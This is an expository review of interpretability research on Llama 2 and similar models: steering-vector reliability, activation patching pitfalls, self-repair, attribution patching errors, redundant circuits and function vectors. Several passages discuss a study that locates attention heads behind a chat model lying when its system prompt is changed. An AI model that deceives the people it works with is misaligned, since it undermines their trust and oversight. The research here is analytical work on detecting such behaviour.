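An average can hide inputs on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. If a vector meant to encourage a behaviour raises its probability by 0.3 on six questions out of ten and lowers it by 0.2 on the other four, the average effect is a rise of 0.1, which looks like weak but successful steering.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked beyond average results and found substantial limitations. For some concepts, whether steering worked on a given input depended in large part on a spurious bias in the data rather than on the concept. A leftover preference for one answer letter would be such a bias. The vectors often still worked when the prompts changed, but for several concepts, reasonable changes of wording made them fail. They transferred somewhat better between settings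 where the model already behaved similarly, but this similarity only partly predicted success.

One cause of unreliable steering is visible in the activations before anyone applies the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well the differences $d_i$ from individual question pairs agree with their average $v$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

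Steering tended to be more effective when agreement was higher and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were more clearly separated. If the differences all have length 1, the agreement equals the length of $v$. For example, if half of them point along $(1, 0)$ and half along $(0, 1)$, then $v = (0.5, 0.5)$, and its length and the agreement are both about 0.71. With differences of length 1, a short $v$ is therefore a sign that no single direction fits all the examples.

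Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length. This makes the multipliers comparable across behaviours, but removes differences in length that could indicate how well the examples behind each vector agreed. At the same multiplier, a vector averaged from conflicting examples is applied as strongly as one averaged from examples that agree. This could help explain why some behaviours responded much less than others, and researchers could check this with the published code.

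These failures limit how strongly a successful steering vector can support the reuse hypothesis. If a behaviour corresponds to several directions that depend on the prompt, base and chat models could share the average direction but use different directions for particular questions.

### Following instructions in OLMo 2

The clearest recent claim that tuning adds something new is about instruction following. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Besides the base model, OLMo 2 has public versions from different stages of tuning, which Llama 2 lacks.

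The researchers first tested whether a model summarises an instruction before it processes the question. In one run, the prompt contained an instruction, such as to state whether an animal can fly, followed by an animal's name. In another, a meaningless filler token replaced the instruction. Copying the residual-stream vector from the instruction's last token onto the filler made the right answer more likely, so the vector at that position contains information about the task. The researchers call it an instruction vector, by analogy with function vectors, which represent a task that the model has picked up from examples.

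Copying the vectors at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This could partly come from the measure, which is the reciprocal of the answer's rank. Moving an answer from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09, while moving it from rank 10 to rank 1 adds 0.9, so two tenfold improvements can look like an interaction between layers. The same pattern appeared in the logits, so the measure does not fully explain it. But the researchers ran their statistical test only on the ten layer pairs with the largest effects for each task, which favours pairs whose combined effect happened to be high.

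Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced which attention heads in the 1B models carried information from the instruction to the answer. For several instructions, the heads in the first few layers were nearly identical, but those in later layers differed. They conclude that the instruction vector selects which later circuit processes the question. They say that the base model can form the same vectors, but that only tuning makes them select a circuit.

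If this is right, the representation of the task and perhaps the circuits would come from pretraining, and tuning would build the connection between them, so neither hypothesis is quite correct. But the main text doesn't quantify the difference between base and tuned models, and the tracing has the same weakness as Dutta and colleagues', since it follows only each head's largest attention weight.

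Researchers could also test the claim in Llama 2 without the missing intermediate versions, by copying instruction vectors between the 7B base and chat models. If the claim is right, a vector from the base model should work in the chat model, because both models form it, but a vector from the chat model should have much less effect in the base model, whose later layers haven't learned to respond to it.

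## When does a patching or circuit result mislead?

Nearly every causal claim about Llama 2 so far rests on replacing or removing activations and measuring how the output changes. A researcher can do this correctly and still infer a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Five sources of error are well documented, but mostly in GPT-2 and other models, so the claim that they also affect Llama 2 is an inference from its similar design.

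### Peaks that depend on the prompts and the measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corrupting a prompt matters by repeating an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The original experiment added random noise to the subject's embeddings and restored the MLP activations at the subject's last token. Its effects were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but there was no noticeable peak when they swapped the subject for a similar one. The highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with the swap, depending on how many layers they restored together.

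Attention heads gave inconsistent results too. Earlier work had found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the John-and-Mary task, with 13 heads in its main classes. Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name and detected six of the 13 heads when they swapped names and six when they added noise. The two sets can share at most four heads, because the number detected differs in four of the five classes.

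Noise even made a helpful head look harmful. Head 10 of the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is repeated. It reads the noisy embedding directly, and the noise largely removed this attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise always inflates results, since swapping tokens gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

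They also found that restoring several layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. In their search for lying in Llama 2 70B chat, Campbell and colleagues changed the system prompt instead of adding noise, but they patched five layers at a time and measured accuracy, which changes only when "True" overtakes "False" or the reverse. Grouping layers and measuring accuracy could each make layers 19 to 23 look more distinct from their neighbours than they are. Patching single layers and measuring the logit difference would show how sharp the boundary is.

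### Activating a dormant pathway

Instead of patching a whole head or layer, a researcher can patch a single direction $v$ within it, where $v$ has length 1:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{target}})\, v$$

This copies the activation's component along $v$ from the source run and leaves the rest of the activation as it was in the target run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the answer can change even when the model does not store the relevant information along $v$.

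Their basic case needs only two dimensions. Suppose the first number in an activation differs between the two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second number is zero for both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed. Let the source activation be $(1, 0)$ and the target activation $(-1, 0)$. Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

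The second number is now 1, a value it never has in normal runs, so the output changes. Patching only the first number would have no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching only the second would have no effect because it is the same in both runs. Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output because it uses the difference in the first number to activate a pathway through the second that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

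A likely example appears in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. The directions came from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. In the table, 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name, and higher values mean it reversed the preference.

| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
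|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers eliminated most of the patch's effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test (127.5%).

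MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each layer maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. In Llama 2 7B, each layer maps 11,008 values to 4,096, so at least 6,912 dimensions have no effect.

The same problem weakens the claim that a fact is stored where an edit can change it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit used to change facts. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the fact wasn't stored in the edited weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues earlier found that editing a layer can succeed even when patching doesn't locate the fact there.

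### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how networks represent information. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may lie partly along ignored directions.

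They illustrate this with a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input $x$, the three hidden values are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues call $h_3$ the real carrier of the information and the patched direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ illusory.

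Wu and colleagues then apply the test from the table to $h_3$. Removing the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would reject the real carrier.

But this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden values become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes the test. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.) The supposedly illusory direction also passes. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the two patches become identical once we remove the part that doesn't affect the output. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, which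 is too small to settle the argument. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the two roles.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a consistent shift of about half can matter, and three such components together would reliably change the answer.

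In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this overfits the direction to that pair, so it probably wouldn't work for other facts. They also suspect that many directions could change the answer in this way without explaining how the model works. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

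The two groups disagree less about where the information is. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching the best direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP. Researchers can guard against the problem by also patching the whole component and checking that the patched activations stay within their normal range.

In Llama 2, this concern applies to experiments that change activations along truth directions. Marks and Tegmark worked in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. Their difference-of-means method also offers some protection, because it excludes any direction along which true and false statements have the same average. But they computed one direction from statements about cities and applied it to Spanish translations, where different directions may be dormant.

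### Self-repair hides a component's role

If removing a component barely changes the output, the model may not have needed it, or other components may have compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete correctly. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts.

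Removing a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the removal may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Later MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, pushed it down less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

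Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. An ablation sweep would then show less than half of the head's direct contribution.

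Self-repair was common among later heads in several model families, but it was incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that self-repair offsets a fixed share of the effect.

Some of the repair happens without any other head or MLP layer responding. Before the output layer, the model divides the final vector by a scale that depends on its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, with scale $S$ before removal and $S'$ after it,

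$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair and note that it also applies to the kind of rescaling used in LLaMA models.

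Layers may compensate for each other even in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that a layer's contribution often points partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of the earlier contribution, the opposing part of the next layer's contribution changed too. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They didn't test Llama 2. If Llama 2 behaves like Llama 3, removing a layer would also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it, so the output would change less than the removed layer's direct contribution suggests.

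Self-repair could affect any conclusion that a Llama 2 component is unnecessary. For example, replacing the outputs of Campbell and colleagues' 46 heads with values from a lying run hardly lowered honest accuracy on companies, possibly because later heads compensated. Replacing more heads along with the 46, until the honest answer fails, could show which heads compensate. Dutta and colleagues face a related problem because they traced the flow of information in a model with about half of its heads removed, and the remaining heads may have contributed more than they usually do.

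Some tests avoid this problem. In the experiments on forbidden words, Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced single terms in the final sum after every component had run, so the replacement could not change the output of any head or MLP layer. But this kind of test measures only direct effects.

### When a gradient estimate goes wrong

Attribution patching replaces thousands of real patches with one estimate based on gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where its errors come from. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, its true effect is

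$$\Delta = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, which uses the gradient $g$. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the Eiffel Tower example, the estimate was 2.4 and the true effect was 3. If the second term were 0.5, adding it would raise the estimate to 2.9.

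Zhang and Wang found that the error in estimating the effect of patching a neuron comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the neuron's own non-linear function. The curvature of the network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it much worse, with errors above 750%.

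Their correction instead computes the second term through the whole network. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into smaller steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each step. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, "Names" is the John-and-Mary task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
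|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on some tasks and barely helps on others. On factual tasks, the estimates for the most important heads remain poor even after five steps. In Pythia 410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large. The paper's text says one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the 14 combinations of model and task in its main table improved that much.

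Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which is the size of the second term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia 410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

For example, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who ran real patches only on the 20 highest-ranked heads would have missed it. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

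The correction needs one forward and two backward passes for each head, while a real patch needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error. At ten passes a second, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B would take less than two minutes per pair of prompts, so real patches are the better choice for whole heads. For searches too large for this, such as one over the model's 1.6 million edges, a researcher could run real patches on the highest-ranked candidates, and on a random sample of the rest to estimate how many important ones the ranking missed. Zhang and Wang mention a newer method, Guided-AP, that uses a few real patches to correct the other estimates.

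The Llama 2 tests of two-hop questions have a similar limitation. To test the second hop, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues nudged an activation towards the bridge entity and checked which way the output moved. If the output responds very nonlinearly, a small nudge may move it in the opposite direction from fully replacing the activation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search may find a circuit that performs a task well, but other circuits might perform it just as well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 by searching for "sheaves", sets of edges that can do a task when every other edge carries zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

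On the John-and-Mary task, Chen, Jin and colleagues found two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. The researchers call this overlap close to chance, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. Pairs found for other tasks shared between 5% and 11% of their combined edges.

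They explain this by the number of possible combinations of edges. If each edge adds a small amount to the output, many different sets add up to nearly the same total. When the model scores the right answer well above the alternatives, small differences between these totals don't change the answer.

Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf. Analysis starting from these edges found a three-edge chain from the input, through the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10, to the output. The chain alone gave the right name in 86.7% of cases. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge should already break the chain, so the drop after removing two must also involve other connections.

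Without these three edges, the search found no accurate sheaf for the whole task, but it did find accurate ones when the researchers split the task by which name comes first. They conclude that no component is indispensable, though the whole task still has something close to a common core.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that the alternative mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they removed only the first sheaf's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. The second sheaf can do the task when everything else is set to zero, but it evidently doesn't compensate when the first is removed. The experiment shows that the network contains several sets of edges that can do the task, but it doesn't show that the network normally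 runs several independent mechanisms.

How much the circuits vary depends partly on what the search has to preserve. With Edge Pruning, the two most different circuits shared 34% of their combined edges when the search had to match the full model's output distribution, and 6% when it only had to get the task right. Even ACDC, which involves little randomness, gave different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it tested the heads in each layer. These circuits averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. Changing only the names in the prompts changed which edges attribution patching selected.

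Other work points to the same problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues used simple models and tasks to examine formally whether a behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. According to Zhang and Wang, a later study by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that a gradient-based circuit method was unstable when the prompts or settings changed.

The circuits in CodeLlama-13B need the most caution because Bhaskar and colleagues published no repeated searches on that model. Edges that recur across searches would be better candidates for close study than all the edges from a single run, although a recurring edge may still be replaceable.

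### What a careful patching experiment supports

A patching experiment supports a causal claim about how a particular intervention affects a particular measure, for the model and inputs tested. For example, Campbell and colleagues patched Llama 2 70B chat using their original pair of honest and lying prompts. Replacing the outputs of 46 heads at the last 25 positions with values from the honest run raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 83.0%. That result would remain true even if another set of heads had the same effect or another measure ranked the heads differently.

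The experiment doesn't show that these heads are necessary, that they are the only ones that can restore the right answer, or that they represent honesty. Each of those claims needs its own test. To show that the heads are necessary, for example, a researcher has to remove them and rule out that other heads compensate for the loss.

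## Do findings from small models hold in large chat-tuned ones?

Some of the most detailed circuits come from GPT-2 Small, a base model that researchers tested on short sentences about John and Mary. Applying such a result to Llama 2 70B chat in ordinary use assumes that it still holds in a much larger model, after chat tuning, and in open conversation instead of short test prompts. A finding could hold under one of these changes but not another.

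Researchers have tested the effect of model size most often, with several studies running the same experiment on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. There is less evidence on the effect of tuning. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering vectors from Llama 2 7B and its chat version, but the best comparison of a whole circuit before and after tuning used LLaMA 1. Hardly any studies have tested open conversation. Even with chat models, researchers mostly ask one question and measure the first word of the answer.

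### Multiple-choice questions in a 70B model

Even when a method works on a large model, it may not find the same things it found in a small one. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tests circuit analysis on Chinchilla 70B, a base model from Google DeepMind that, like Llama 2 70B, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each.

The researchers chose the task of answering multiple-choice questions by letter, which smaller Chinchilla models can't do. Given five solved examples, the 1B, 7B and 70B models chose the right letter 25%, 26% and 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option, the 7B reached 32%, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't convert it into a letter. It also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word. The smaller models therefore had no working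 circuit to compare with the 70B's. The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, so models trained on other data may learn the skill at a smaller size.

To find the components that produce the answer, the study measured each one's direct contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. It subtracted the average over the four letters, since raising all four equally doesn't favor any of them. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. Replacing the outputs of these 45 with their outputs on a prompt with a different correct answer was enough to recover most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

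Patching one component at a time showed that the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, possibly because of self-repair. Head 18 of layer 24 had a large total effect because other heads use its output. It moves information from the text of the right option to the last position, where "correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it into the answer.

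### What do the letter heads represent?

Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the correct letter heads represent a position in a list. A head's query would encode "third item", for example, the key at "C" would match it, and the value would supply the letter. If so, the heads should also work when the options have other labels.

They first simplified the heads by subtracting the average query and key and keeping only three dimensions of each. The heads still worked as well as before on the original questions. This suggests that they use little information beyond what separates the four options, but it doesn't show what that information represents. Four cluster centres, measured from their average, always fit in three dimensions, whether they represent positions in a list or the letters A to D.

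Changing the prompts was a better test of meaning:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | The simplified attention recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | The model did the task poorly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

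With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were less distinct from the average. The heads therefore seem to use both list position and the identity of particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the mechanism as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that names such as "item number" are only approximate and could not be used to predict what happens with labels such as "12CD".

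Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this scale, but the simple description of the heads no longer held when the labels changed. It is equally unclear what the 46 heads that Campbell and colleagues identified in Llama 2 70B chat represent.

### Size or type of attention?

Llama 2 70B uses grouped-query attention, unlike the smaller 7B and 13B models. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this difference affects how easily researchers can locate a circuit more than the number of parameters does.

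The preprint compares Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were to complete sentences about two people, continue repeated random sequences, and recall facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed the most important heads one at a time until performance fell by 80%. The table gives the number of heads removed. The last column uses only facts that every model in the same family knew.

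| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Standard | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The text of the preprint gives eight removals, not one, for facts in Qwen2.5 0.5B.)

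The counts aren't directly comparable because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disables every head that uses it, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. The five highest-scoring heads for the names task in each Qwen model all belong to a single group, as we would expect if removing any one of them removed the whole group. If we count every disabled head, this task required removing six or seven heads in Qwen and only two to five in Pythia, so the advantage of grouped attention disappears. The advantage remains for the facts in the table, but four removals were enough for the facts that Pythia 6.9B could recall.

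The single group may also do something that many tasks need. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the same half of the first layer's heads broke both the names task and factual recall. Early heads in Llama 2 7B merge the pieces of split words, and losing a function like that would impair almost any task. Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers as a control, but this doesn't show whether the group in the first layer is specific to either task. Measuring how much worse the model predicts ordinary text without the group would help show this.

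Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. The factual prompts differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. Separating the effect of attention type from that of training would require models that differ only in attention type.

A similar problem affects comparisons within Llama 2, since both size and attention type change between the 13B and the 70B. In the forbidden-word experiments, Wang and colleagues needed almost the same number of components to match the full suppression effect at all three sizes. They replaced the output of each head separately, so shared values don't distort these counts. If grouped attention concentrated every circuit into a few heads, the number should have dropped at 70B. But this comparison covers only one task and the last step of its circuit.

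### Would a second training run produce the same heads?

Even two models of the same size and design may not have matching attention heads, because training starts from random weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models with 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained most designs 50 times and those the size of GPT-2 Small five times, using different starting weights each time.

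They compared heads by their attention patterns. For head $h$ in one run, they looked for the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of each other run, then averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \max_{h'} \; \text{mean}_p \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

Here $A_h(p)$ is the table of attention weights on prompt $p$, $N$ is the number of runs, and $n$ counts the other runs. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same pattern. The comparison allows for heads changing their order within a layer, so head 3 in one run can match head 7 in another.

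In an eight-layer model, the average stability of attention heads fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were usually the least stable, and the drop was larger in deeper models. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights at each step, made heads in deeper models considerably more stable with little change in how well the models predicted text. Meta used AdamW for Llama 2, so results from models trained without it may understate how stable Llama 2's heads are.

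The measure captures where heads attend but not what they copy, so two heads with identical attention patterns could write different information. Heads could also appear stable because they put most of their attention on the first token. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

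In Llama 2, components are much harder to match across model sizes than between a base model and its chat version. Each chat model started from its base model's weights, but the 7B, 13B and 70B models were trained separately. There is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 18 in the 7B chat model to have a counterpart at the same place in the 13B, so researchers have to look for heads with the same function.

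### Following function vectors through the Llama 2 family

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", it should answer "dry", although nobody has stated the rule. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a representation of the task that researchers can extract and use elsewhere. They tested the three Llama 2 base models as well as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two older open models. Their method has five steps:

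1. Give the model many prompts with ten correct example pairs for task $t$, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $h$ $\bar{a}_h^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "small", and record the probability of the right answer to the final word.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

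$$\text{effect}(h) = p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled},\; h := \bar{a}_h^t\big) - p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled}\big)$$

4. Average the effect over all tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest averages. Todd and colleagues kept 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, 50 in the 13B and 100 in the 70B, or about 2% to 3% of the heads in each model.
5. Add up the averages of the chosen heads for one task. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of chosen heads, the function vector is

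$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task gets its own vector. Todd and colleagues tested a vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

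| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks, the vectors gave Llama 2 70B an accuracy of 74.2% when the prompt contained no examples. This figure includes only words that the model gets right after ten correct examples, so it measures how much of the model's existing ability the vectors can trigger, not how well the model does the tasks overall.

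In GPT-J, adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5%, so selecting specific heads makes a large difference. Function vectors worked best when added at early and middle layers and had much less effect at late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that a vector triggers computation in later layers instead of adding the answer directly. They report consistent results for all three Llama 2 sizes.

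Later research still builds on selecting heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads in the same way across 37 tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require shuffled prompts or patching.

### Function vectors in 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether function vectors work as well outside the models in which Todd and colleagues found them. They used models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B and the base version of Llama 2 70B. They also tested task vectors, which replace the entire residual-stream vector at one layer with one from a prompt containing examples. For each model and task, they compared the resulting accuracy with the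 model's accuracy when given five examples.

| Method | Model–task pairs above half of five-example accuracy | Pairs above 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

The default settings may put the original method at a slight disadvantage, because they used at most 16 heads for models up to 14B and 64 for larger ones, fewer than Todd and colleagues used for Llama 2. The best settings favor the method, because Da Silva and colleagues tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer (2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model) and took the best result on 50 test words. Some of those successes could be luck, yet nearly half of the pairs still didn't pass 90%.

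The idea that a few heads perform the task also failed in some models. In Mistral 7B v0.3, function vectors for capital cities had no effect until they included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and they kept improving up to 512. Translating from English tended to need more heads than translating into English. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' designs, including the number of key-value heads, and found no clear pattern. This is some evidence that attention type does not generally explain differences between models, though they measured steering success rather than circuit size.

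Llama 2 7B is one of their examples of the original, more reliable behaviour. The result at all three Llama 2 sizes therefore seems real, but it did not predict what would happen in other model families. Results are also uneven in newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced its main results with function vectors, but in Gemma 3 it could not get the vectors to trigger tasks without examples.

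Findings can fail to transfer even from LLaMA 1 to Llama 2. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method originally evaluated on LLaMA 1. It is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On a truthfulness test with one correct option per question, DoLa raised LLaMA 1 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32, but Llama 2 7B stayed at 0.29 and Llama 2 70B fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The method relies on factual knowledge building up gradually across the layers, but in several models the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer.

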